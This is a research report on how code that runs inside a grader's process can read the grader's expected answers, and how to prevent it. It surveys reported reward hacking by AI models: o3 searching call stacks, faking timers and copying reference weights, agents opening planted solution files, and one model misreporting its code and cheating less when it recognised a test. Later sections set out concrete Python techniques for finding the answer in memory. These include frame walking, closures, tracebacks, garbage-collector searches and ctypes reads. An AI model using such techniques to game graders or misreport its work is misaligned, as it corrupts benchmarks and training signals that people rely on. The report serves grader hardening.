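# How submitted code can read a grader's answers from memory, and how to prevent it

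## What happens when a grader runs someone else's code?

An automatic grader is a program that runs other programs and scores them. AI companies and researchers use graders to measure how well language models write code, and to train models to write it better. Many tasks require only that the code give the right output, but performance tasks also require it to be fast. The grader compares the output with the correct answer, which it often computes just before it runs the model's code. If both computations happen inside the same running program, the model's code can search that program's memory for the answer and return it without computing it.

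### The scoring loop

Many performance tasks involve GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU) and do the heavy arithmetic inside AI systems. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, is a common benchmark for writing these kernels, with 250 core tasks. In each task, the model gets working code in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and must write a faster replacement that computes the same thing. The PyTorch code is the reference implementation, the trusted and usually slower program that produces the correct output. The model's replacement is the candidate code.

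For each candidate, the grader works through roughly these steps:

1. Make the inputs. In KernelBench these are arrays of random numbers with fixed shapes.
2. Run the reference implementation on the inputs and keep the result, which is the expected output.
3. Run the candidate on the same inputs.
4. Compare the two outputs. Computers round their arithmetic, and a faster method may add the same numbers in a different order, so tiny differences are legitimate. The grader accepts anything within a tolerance, which KernelBench sets at a generous 0.01 (both absolute and relative).
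5. Time the candidate and divide the reference implementation's time by the candidate's. The quotient is the speedup: a candidate that needs half the time has a speedup of 2.

A candidate's speedup counts only if its output matches the expected output on five sets of random inputs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab used five sets rather than more to keep evaluation fast. The inputs are random because a model that knew them in advance could write the answers into its code. Random inputs don't stop code from reading the answer in memory, since the grader computes the expected output for each new input and the code can find it there.

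*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes another grader, which compiles the candidate, requires every element of its output to be within 0.001 of the reference, and only then measures speed. It runs the candidate three times to warm up the hardware, then times 100 runs and takes the median. It calculates the speedup relative to code produced by PyTorch's optimising compiler, which is harder to beat than plain PyTorch code.

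### The same score as a benchmark result and as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make whatever scored well more likely. This requires a score that a program can compute easily and without human judgement, which the loop above provides. According to NVIDIA's *Environments*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym training software, the same scores serve as benchmark metrics in evaluation and as the reward signal in training. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the business of building such tasks, and likewise found that tasks and graders serve both purposes. An employee at one startup estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as numerous as those for benchmarks.

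The grader that Tehrani and colleagues built shows how a speedup turns into a reward. A candidate that fails to compile or gives a wrong output gets 0. With the default settings, a correct one gets

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8))

This curve rises with speed and flattens out just below 1. A correct candidate that only matches the baseline earns about 0.55, one that is twice as fast earns about 0.77, and one that is ten times as fast earns more than 0.999. Even an extremely slow candidate earns about 0.31 if its output is correct. Code that copies the expected output therefore earns the reward for correctness, and if the copying is quick, it can also earn the reward for an enormous speedup.

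This is one of several methods. *RLPF* (2026), a paper on training with performance feedback, lists recent systems that reward speedup, running time or the rate of arithmetic.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers reserve the term for exploits during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring function. The wider sense fits graders better, since the same grader often scores code both during training and outside it. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a simple case from the training of a coding model. The first version of the model's reward required correct numbers and the presence of a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. Some responses handed the computation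 to the existing library and put a nominal Triton wrapper around it. Others launched a kernel that only copied its input to its output. Both kinds of response produced the expected output and earned the reward.

A false score on a benchmark misleads the people who read the results. In training it does more damage, because training then reinforces the behaviour that earned the score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model exploited its scoring more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was much larger on coding tasks (301%) than on others (43%). They couldn't tell whether the models had practised similar exploits during training or had generalised from honest work, so the result is consistent with leaky graders having caused the increase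 but doesn't prove it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

### A toy grader

The leak is easiest to see in a grader small enough to read in full. This one tests a sorting function on a single input:

```
1  function grade(candidate):
2      data = [3, 1, 2]
3      expected = reference_sort(data)   # the answer, [1, 2, 3], now exists
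4      start = clock()
5      output = candidate(data)          # untrusted code runs here
6      elapsed = clock() - start
7      if output != expected: return 0
8      return reference_time / elapsed
```

Here `reference_time` is the reference implementation's running time, which the grader has measured beforehand. Real graders use many inputs and often check correctness and speed in separate runs, but the order of events in lines 3 to 7 is realistic. An example in the documentation of *PyGPUBench*, a library for timing GPU kernels that may be written to cheat, also computes the expected output before the candidate runs.

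At line 5, the grader has passed the candidate only the list [3, 1, 2]. The sorted list [1, 2, 3] is in `expected`, a local variable of `grade` that the candidate can't refer to by name. Whether the answer is as private as it looks in the code depends on where the two functions run.

A process is a running program, and its address space is the memory that its code can reach. Arpaci-Dusseau's *The Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook, divides the address space into the program's instructions, a heap for data the program creates as it runs, and a stack that tracks the chain of function calls and holds their local variables. The operating system gives each process its own address space and works with the hardware to keep these spaces separate. Processes cannot access the contents of one another's address spaces, according to *Virtual Memory*, a chapter of the textbook Dive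 into Systems.

A function call stays within one process. When `grade` calls `candidate` on line 5, `grade` pauses, and its local variables stay in memory because line 7 will need them. The candidate runs in the same address space as the answer. One function can't refer to another's local variables by name, but the hardware doesn't prevent it from reading them. Python also provides ordinary tools for reading them, since debuggers depend on those tools. Code can step from its own stack frame (the record of one active function call) to its caller's, or get a list of live objects from the garbage collector, the part of Python that frees objects no longer in use.

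Searching memory for a sorted list of three numbers is pointless, because sorting them is quicker. The search becomes useful when the honest computation is slow or the model can't write a correct version. Graders for performance tasks tend to use slow computations. Tehrani and colleagues trained only on problems whose baseline took between 1 and 1,000 milliseconds, because timing noise would make shorter measurements unreliable. Copying an answer that is already in memory can take far less time than running such a baseline.

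### Reading the answer, changing the comparison, falsifying the clock

Code that runs in the same process as its grader can attack more than the expected output. It helps to distinguish these attacks because they need different defences.

The candidate reads the answer on line 5 and leaves the rest of the toy grader unchanged. It returns [1, 2, 3], the comparison on line 7 correctly finds a match, and the clock correctly records a short time. The score is still false because the candidate never sorted the list, so making the clock and comparison tamper-proof would not help. The answer can also be somewhere other than a Python variable. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write kernels, includes a safeguard against candidates that request a new block of GPU memory and receive one that still holds the reference implementation's output.

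A candidate can attack line 7 by changing the comparison. Python lets a running program replace functions in modules it has already loaded, which is called monkey-patching, so the candidate can swap the function that compares outputs for one that reports a match whatever the output. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the patching of comparison and timing functions in a table of known hacks taken from an earlier benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026).

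Falsifying the clock attacks lines 4 and 6. The output may be right, and the candidate may even have done all the work, but the measured time is wrong. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on neural-processing chips, defines it as changing the synchronisation, timing or profiling "so the measured interval no longer reflects candidate execution". A candidate can do this without tampering with the clock. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and a simple timer measures only the default one. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the candidate puts the real computation on a second stream and returns at once. The timer records little more than the time taken to launch the work, and the second stream may have finished and produced the correct output by the time the grader checks it. *CUDA-L1* (2025), an early project to train a model on speedups, reports improper timing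 among the first hacks its model learned, against a KernelBench timer that recorded events on the main stream.

Some exploits resemble reading the grader's answers from memory but belong in other categories. The agents in SOL-ExecBench sometimes computed a result during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. This is a timing exploit, because the candidate reused an answer that it had computed itself. The iCoder model's wrappers called a library that did compute the output, but doing so broke the terms of the task.

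The rest of this report is about code that reads the answer. It covers the other two attacks only where a defence against one of them also stops code from reading the answer, or where people mistakenly think it does.

### Why designers put everything in one process

There are decent reasons to run the candidate in the grader's own process, as the toy grader does. The most obvious is simplicity. Calling a function takes one line, whereas running the candidate in another process means sending the inputs across, getting the outputs back, and deciding what to do when the other process crashes or never replies. That extra work brings little benefit when the grader's author wrote or trusts the code, and much benchmarking practice developed around trusted code. According to PyGPUBench's documentation, existing tools generally assume a cooperative kernel.

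Sharing a process is also faster. A new process has to start Python, load PyTorch and prepare the GPU before it can run anything, and a training run repeats the evaluation for a very large number of candidates. Evaluation already takes long enough that designers look for other ways to save time. Tehrani and colleagues stored past results to avoid grading the same code twice, which saved 227.6 hours of evaluation in three weeks even though the stored results covered only about 16% of requests. *Painless Reproducible Evaluation of LLM Generated GPU Kernels*, a blog post from a company that sells the infrastructure for separate evaluation, calls the shared process "fast but fragile". It is describing accidental failures, in which one faulty kernel can crash the process or leave the GPU in a broken state that makes later, valid kernels fail. These failures are a reason to use separate processes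 even when cheating isn't a concern.

The most serious reason to run submitted code in the grader's own process is accurate timing. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that adding running time to the reward often fails in practice because small problems such as measurement noise overwhelm the signal. Designers therefore want the clock as close to the submitted code as possible. On a GPU, the usual timing markers, CUDA events, have to be recorded in the same process as the kernel they time. PyGPUBench's developers conclude that a separate process "fundamentally clashes" with timing very short kernels.

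Their library starts a new Python process for each benchmark. This protects the program that requested the benchmark, but the candidate still shares an address space with the code that times and checks it, as the developers acknowledge. They wrote the main benchmarking logic in compiled C++ to make attacks harder, and they assume that a reward-hacking model is "rather unlikely" to produce a sophisticated low-level exploit. That assumption becomes less reliable as models improve.

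## What did METR see o3 do, and how common is such behaviour?

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw OpenAI's reasoning model o3 submit code that searched the call stack for the expected output. In the toy grader, such code would move from its own stack frame to `grade`'s and read `expected`.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) summarises METR's 15-day tests of early versions of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. METR detected reward hacking by o3 in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but the frequency varied between tasks. One task, Optimize a Kernel, is from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research work, and asks the model to make a particular GPU operation run faster. In 5 of 24 runs (21%), o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function. With so few runs, the underlying rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 9% to 40%), but it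 is well above 1%.

In the system card's one example of this tampering, o3 replaced the calls to the timing functions so that they recorded a minimal running time, which produced an implausibly high score. OpenAI's summary doesn't break the five cases down by method, so the 21% can't serve as a rate for call-stack searches. Tampering with the timer and searching the call stack both usually depend on the code sharing a process with the grader.

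METR scored successful hacks as 0 when it estimated that o3 could complete tasks about an hour and a half long with 50% reliability. This correction works only if the hacks are noticed. An impossibly short running time is a warning sign, but comparing a copied answer with the grader's answer can't expose the copying, because the two match. OpenAI concluded that detecting reward hacking reliably will probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning.

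### Copying the reference weights

In a one-week project, a software engineer later tried to reproduce o3's cheating using a different RE-Bench task. The task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The scorer times the script and checks that the total difference between the trained weights and a reference set is below a threshold.

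o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs, according to another language model that judged the transcripts. The shortcut was to copy the reference weights and skip the training. This is the same kind of cheating as the call-stack search, in that the model hands in the grader's own answer, but it requires no search of a running program's memory. The reference weights were simply available to copy.

The engineer then added a sentence saying that o3couldn't just copy the reference model, but this made no difference, and neither did a much longer prompt that repeated the ban. A warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating from all 10 runs to 3. In the other seven, o3 tried plausible ways to speed up the training. Ten runs per prompt is a small sample, and the engineer had checked the judge on only a few examples, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. It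 is harder to say why the threat worked when the ban hadn't. Some of o3's visible reasoning treated the task as a competition with a scoreboard, which is a setting where disqualification would matter. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

### Answers left in files

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes another case in which o3 took a precomputed answer. The model had to find certain records in a large service log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. Instead, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of grader data that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two steps. When Thaman removed that folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

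Thaman tested 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on multi-step tasks with shortcuts of this sort. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-V3, which cheated in only 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mostly on imitating examples, so the gap adds to the evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though the two training pipelines also differ in other ways. Simple changes to the environment, such as restricting access to files, cut exploits by 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

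More recent models have had a larger test of the same temptation. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted answers in all 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents do programming and system administration on a command line. They added a folder called `admin` to each task, containing the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining what these files were. Monitoring software logged every access to the planted files, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether an agent had looked. Each of five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, from no warning at all to an explicit ban on reading the folder. These are the percentages of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

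| Model | No warning | "There may be a vulnerability; avoid it" | "There may be an information leak; don't exploit it" | "Don't access solution or test files" | "Don't read `admin`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

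(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.)

Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because designers can ask a model not to cheat but can't name a vulnerability they don't know about. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models and didn't help with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more specific warnings worked better, but a designer who knows enough to write "don't read `admin`" could remove the folder instead. Even with that wording, GLM-5.2 executed the solution script in one run and then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but perhaps not running them.

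I would expect the no-warning column to overstate dishonesty.

The note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid opening them, so an agent that opened them hadn't disobeyed an instruction. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read a test file containing the full reference solution, and offered to redo the work without it. The monitoring software counts this the same as silent copying, which is reasonable for a benchmark because the score is contaminated either way. The figures also exclude any exploit that doesn't touch the planted files, so Roth and colleagues describe them as a lower bound on reward hacking.

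The agents cheated more on harder tasks, which Roth and colleagues defined as those that took models longer to solve. Thaman likewise found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had higher exploit rates on harder versions. Difficulty might therefore partly explain why o3 tampered so often with the kernel task. But with the vaguest warning, half of the agents' first accesses to the planted files came in the first quarter of a run, so agents weren't using the files only as a last resort.

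### One model, very different rates

Rates of cheating depend heavily on the test. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. Roth and colleagues also ran it and three of the other models on two older benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by special-casing the tests, all four models cheated on 78–100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted files but the least on ImpossibleBench.

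Older figures vary for the same reason. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found reward hacking in 0.7% of attempts at its unambiguous problems. It reports that METR found reward hacking in 18 of GPT-5's 789 attempts (2.3%) at METR's more complex tasks. METR's detection also missed about one in six hacks.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. The methods included searching the internet for published solutions, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the evaluation software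 for leaked answers.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a larger study by the security company Dreadnode, with 22 models and 23 tasks. Without a warning, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Discarding those runs lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest warning, which listed prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, which holds a grader's answers.

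### The newest models

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

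Gray Swan's test defines reward hacking broadly, to include tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate of reward hacking in such scenarios suggests that a model generally behaves well, but it is only indirect evidence about what the model's code does inside a grader.

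HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, separates the two Anthropic models that tied on Gray Swan's test. Most of it consists of honeypots, environments that deliberately offer a chance to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5, the next lowest, in about 30%. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and most of its cheating occurred in two. peralice at first thought the benchmark's graders had misjudged some of those runs, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions looked honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code, in ways that materially changed what the solution did.

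### Does it matter whether a model knows that it is being tested?

A model might cheat less because it is less inclined to cheat, or because it has recognised a test. To investigate, peralice took a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 cheated and added one line to the start of the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But Fable 5.2's large drop suggests that some of its good results on honeypots may come from recognising them.

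peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task with a genuine flaw in its grader, where the model had to make existing code run faster. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader timed, and tailored its optimisations to the evaluation's inputs. peralice's tentative conclusion is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, despite its much lower rate on HoneyBench. This matters for graders that share a process with candidate code. An expected output in memory is normally an oversight by the grader's author, with none of the signs that might give away a planted temptation.

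Anthropic's audits also found that awareness of being tested affects its models' choices. Its investigators reviewed transcripts of automated tests using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. The readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. We therefore can't tell from the 43% how much more Mythos 5.2 would cheat if it thought nobody was testing it.

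### No rate for reading answers from memory

None of these studies reports how often models read the expected output from a grader's memory. Roth and colleagues' closest figure is for a planted reference solution, which agents opened in 222 of 2,183 runs (about 10%) across all models and instructions. That solution was in a file, and the monitoring software would not have detected a search of memory.

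The rate of copying answers from memory could be lower or higher. It could be lower because a model has to write code specifically to find a value in a running grader, usually without having seen the grader's memory. Opening a file in the working folder takes one command, and an agent may come across the file while exploring. But performance tasks are often hard and give extra reward for speed, which makes a copied answer more valuable. Monitoring designed for files or web searches would also miss this copying, so the measured rate of cheating could be low even if models cheat often.

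## How can Python code find a value that nobody passed to it?

Searching a running grader takes more effort than opening a file in the working folder, but Python's standard library includes the tools for it. When a program examines its own running state, such as its active functions and live objects, programmers call this introspection. Suppose the toy grader is a Python program running on CPython, the standard version of the language. The candidate can reach `expected` in several ways. The simplest starts from the record Python keeps of each function call.

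### The answer is one frame up

When a program calls a function, Python adds a frame to the top of the stack, and it removes the frame when the function returns. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a frame as holding the call's arguments, its local variables and the point in the caller to return to. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Python, references between the frames form the stack. Code that has one frame can therefore follow these references to the others.

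This is the stack while line 5 of the toy grader runs:

```
module      the script that called grade
            variables: grade, reference_sort, reference_time
               ^
               |  caller
grade       paused at line 5
            variables: candidate, data = [3, 1, 2],
                       expected = [1, 2, 3], start = 81.402
               ^
               |  caller
candidate   running now
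            variables: items = [3, 1, 2]
```

The variables `output` and `elapsed` don't exist yet, because line 5 hasn't finished.

According to the Python documentation's *inspect* page, a frame's `f_back` attribute is the caller's frame, and its `f_locals` attribute gives the local variables by name. The candidate can get its own frame from a standard function, follow `f_back` once to the frame of `grade`, and look up `expected` in that frame's `f_locals`.

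A programmer does the same thing by hand in a debugger. This is a shortened session in pdb, Python's own debugger, with the program paused inside the candidate:

```
(Pdb) where
  toy_grader.py(10)<module>()
  toy_grader.py(5)grade()
> submission.py(2)candidate()
(Pdb) p items
[3, 1, 2]
(Pdb) p expected
*** NameError: name 'expected' is not defined
(Pdb) up
> toy_grader.py(5)grade()
(Pdb) p expected
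[1, 2, 3]
```

The command `where` lists the frames, `p` prints a value and `up` moves to the caller. The error in the middle occurs because Python's scoping rules don't make `expected` visible inside the candidate. It is a local variable one frame up. Pdb is written in Python and normally runs in the same process as the program it examines, with no special privileges, so the candidate can follow the same references. METR saw o3's code do this by searching the call stack.

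Real graders usually have more frames between the candidate and the answer. The function that computes the expected output might call a timing helper, which calls a PyTorch wrapper, which calls the candidate. These extra frames offer little protection, because `inspect.stack` returns a list of every frame from the current function to the outermost call, so the candidate doesn't need to know how far up the answer is. Running the candidate in another thread, a separate line of execution within the same process, doesn't help much either. The Python documentation's *sys* page describes a function that returns the topmost frame of every thread.

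Since Python 3.13, the candidate can also change the values it finds, because `f_locals` is now what the Python documentation calls a "write-through view" of a function's live variables. The candidate could replace `expected` with [0, 0, 0], return [0, 0, 0] and pass the comparison. This is closer to tampering with the comparison than to reading the answer, and it doesn't require the correct output.

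The grader could run `del expected` before it calls the candidate. This deletes the name, which is only a reference to the list. CPython frees an object when its reference count reaches zero. If `expected` was the only reference, the list is gone and line 7 has nothing to compare with. If the grader keeps another reference so that line 7 still works, the list stays in memory, where the candidate may be able to reach it.

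### Variables outside the call stack

A grader's author might keep the expected outputs at module level, outside any function, so that several functions can use them. Each function has an attribute that leads to the variables of the module that defines it, and each frame has a similar one. Python also keeps a table of imported modules. The candidate can therefore reach the outputs with only the module's name, or with one of the grader's functions or frames. It also has more time to find them, because module variables remain after a function returns. Deleting the variable removes the value only if nothing else, such as a list of results, still refers to it.

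Some authors try to hide the answer inside a nested function:

```
def make_checker(expected):
    def check(output):
        return output == expected
    return check
```

After `make_checker` returns, its frame is gone and no module has a variable called `expected`, but `check` still works because Python keeps the value in a cell. The Python documentation's *Cell Objects* page describes a cell as an object for variables that more than one scope uses. `inspect.getclosurevars` takes a function and returns the outside variables it refers to, with their current values. The candidate has to find `check` first, but the grader usually keeps it in a variable to call later, and the candidate can find that variable through the frames.

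The answer has to stay in the cell until `check` has run, which happens after the candidate finishes. Running `del expected` inside `make_checker` empties the cell, so `check` fails with an error. Deleting another name for the same list leaves the cell's reference in place.

Submitted code can also find an answer in a paused generator. A generator is a function that produces values one at a time and pauses in between, which makes it convenient for supplying test cases. A paused generator has no frame on the call stack, but its local variables stay in memory, and `inspect.getgeneratorlocals` returns them by name. If the generator computes the expected output before it hands over the input, submitted code that has a reference to the generator can read the output. One of the grader's variables may hold that reference. The generator can delete its variable for the output before it pauses, but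 this won't help if it has also handed the output to the grader.

### Frames kept by errors

A frame normally disappears when its function returns, but an error can preserve it. When a function raises an error, Python builds a traceback, the chain of records used to print file names and line numbers, and each record refers to a frame. According to the CPython developers' notes, a frame becomes visible to Python code when the program creates a backtrace or asks for the frame, and the resulting object can outlive the call. A grader that stores an error, perhaps for a report, may therefore also store all the local variables of the functions that failed.

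Suppose `grade` raises an error when the outputs differ, and the surrounding program saves the error and lets the candidate try again. The saved traceback contains the old frame of `grade`, including `expected`. The candidate has to find the saved error, but it doesn't need the name of the function that failed. The old answer is useful only if the grader reuses inputs instead of making new random ones for the next attempt. A grader reuses inputs if, for example, it times a candidate on the same data it used for the correctness check.

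By then, the function has ended and can't run `del` on its own variables. The grader can discard the error, or call the frame's `clear` method, which drops the references to its local variables. Just dropping its reference to the frame may not be enough because, according to the Python documentation, storing frames can create reference cycles, where objects refer to one another in a loop. Their reference counts never reach zero, so everything they refer to can stay in memory much longer than the programmer expects.

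Python programmers have mostly treated this as a problem of wasted memory. Hazel (2006) reported odd behaviour when a program stores error information, and attached a demonstration, `eat_memory.py`. In 2013 another developer added a patch, `clear-tb-frames`, to the same report.

The candidate can also get its first frame by raising an error, catching it and taking the frame from the traceback. This doesn't require importing `inspect` or `sys`, so banning those two modules wouldn't block access to the call stack.

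### The garbage collector's list

The searches above start from a frame, function, module or stored error, but code can also search through the garbage collector without any of these. The collector tracks objects that might be part of a reference cycle, because reference counting alone can't free cycles. According to the Python documentation's *gc* page, `gc.get_objects` returns a list of all the objects the collector tracks.

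An object on this list doesn't need a name. Suppose that the author of the toy grader gets rid of the variable `expected` and writes this instead:

```
if reference_sort(data) != candidate(data): return 0
```

Python evaluates the left side first and holds the result as a temporary value while the candidate runs. The result isn't among the local variables in the frame of `grade`, but the garbage collector tracks it because it is a list.

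The collector's list generally leaves out simple values such as numbers and strings, because they can't refer to anything and so can't form cycles. It can also drop containers that hold only simple values. The *Technical notes* page for refcycle, a tool that maps references between live objects, gives an example with nested tuples of numbers, where the count of tracked objects may change from one collection to the next. If the toy grader stored its answer as the tuple (1, 2, 3), that tuple could drop off the list. The list includes PyTorch's arrays, called tensors, but not NumPy's arrays. However, the collector often tracks the lists and dictionaries that contain NumPy arrays, and `gc.get_referents` returns the objects that a container refers to.

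Another function, `gc.get_referrers`, returns the containers that refer to a given object. This is a particular problem for graders, because they pass the candidate an object to start from, the input. If the grader stores each test case as a pair of input and expected output, the candidate can call the function on the input to find the pair, then read the expected output from it. This works whatever the answer looks like and whatever the grader's author named it.

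Deleting a name doesn't stop code from finding the value unless that name held the last reference to it. According to the Python documentation, an object in a reference cycle can remain even after every outside reference is gone, until the next garbage collection. To remove the answer before calling the candidate, a grader would have to delete every reference and run a full collection, but it would then have no answer left in Python to compare with the candidate's output.

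### Reading memory directly

Python objects are stored as bytes in the process's memory, and code can read those bytes without going through the objects. One way is to use `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call compiled libraries. The Python documentation's *ctypes* page opens by warning that the module gives access to "the process's memory, bypassing Python's safety mechanisms", and that incorrect use can reveal sensitive information. A `ctypes` pointer normally points to one item or an array of items, but code can index past the end of that data and read or change whatever is there.

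Such a search can cover the whole address space, including values that have no Python object. Variables in compiled code, such as PyGPUBench's C++ benchmarking logic, are not in Python frames or on the garbage collector's list, but they are still in memory that the submitted code can reach.

Reading raw memory is harder than searching objects. The code needs an address, or a way to recognise the answer from its bytes alone, and it has to know how the program lays out its data. If it reads an address the process isn't using, the process will usually crash. Python makes this somewhat easier when the code already has an object. In CPython, the built-in function `id` returns the object's memory address, according to the Python documentation's *Data model* page.

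Banning `ctypes` wouldn't prevent this in many kernel tasks, because the model is supposed to submit compiled code. A candidate often consists of Python code, a GPU kernel and some C++ that launches the kernel. The C++ loads into the grader's process and runs on the CPU, where it can read the process's memory without going through Python, so Python's scoping rules don't apply to it.

This is also the only route that may still reach the value after the last reference to it is deleted. CPython normally marks freed memory as available without erasing it, so the old bytes stay there until something overwrites them. Large arrays are often safer than small ones because the memory allocator tends to return large blocks to the operating system, and the process then loses access to them. This applies to the computer's main memory. The numbers in a GPU tensor are on the graphics card, where PyTorch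 manages freed memory differently.

### How a search recognises the answer

In a stack frame, the variable's name is often enough to identify the answer. Graders tend to use obvious names such as `expected`, and the code of many benchmarks is public, so a model may have seen the exact names in its training data. The garbage collector's list has no names, and it can be very long in a program that has loaded PyTorch. But the candidate has to produce an output of the right type and shape, so it can narrow the search to objects that match.

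Suppose the task is to multiply a 1,024 × 512 matrix by a 512 × 2,048 matrix. The answer is a 1,024 × 2,048 matrix with 2,097,152 entries. If each entry takes 4 bytes, the data take up 8 MiB. A search for tensors with this shape and number format would skip nearly everything else in the program, including both inputs. Size alone is a weaker clue, because Python's `sys.getsizeof` counts only an object's own memory, and its documentation doesn't guarantee correct results for types from outside the standard library.

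Some operations, such as adding 1 to every entry, produce an output with the same shape as the input. The candidate can exclude the input because it already has a reference to it. If several objects remain, it can compute a few entries itself and see which object matches. This check takes little computation. In the matrix example, one entry takes 512 multiplications, while the full product takes about 1.07 billion by the ordinary method.

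If the candidate finds no match, it can still compute the output itself, losing only the time it spent searching. The same program might therefore copy the answer in one grader and compute it in another, so a test run in a different environment wouldn't necessarily expose the cheating.

Searching for a value by its type and shape is ordinary debugging practice. Xiang and colleagues illustrate their debugging tool for AI agents with a real bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The agent sets a breakpoint that pauses the program only when two arguments are both 2 × 2 NumPy arrays. It then examines the paused function's variables and finds that the code has filled part of a matrix with ones instead of the correct values. A cheating candidate would apply a similar test to the objects in a grader's memory.

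Models seem well able to use this kind of information, even to fix bugs, which is much harder than looking up one value in a caller's frame. The tool gave a basic agent a record of each function call, including its arguments, return value and every change to its variables. With the tool, the agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, fixed 63.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. When the agent had only pdb, it spent 29 steps on the Astropy bug without clear progress, mainly because it had to advance line by line.

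Some developers also train models directly on the contents of frames. Beck and colleagues describe Code World Model, a language model trained on recordings of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran, including the values of local variables. They themselves fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters to predict what a debugger would show next, and it was right more than 90% of the time for each of the main debugger commands. None of this training was about cheating, and I would not infer from it that these models search graders. But it would be unwise to rely on models not knowing how the call stack works.

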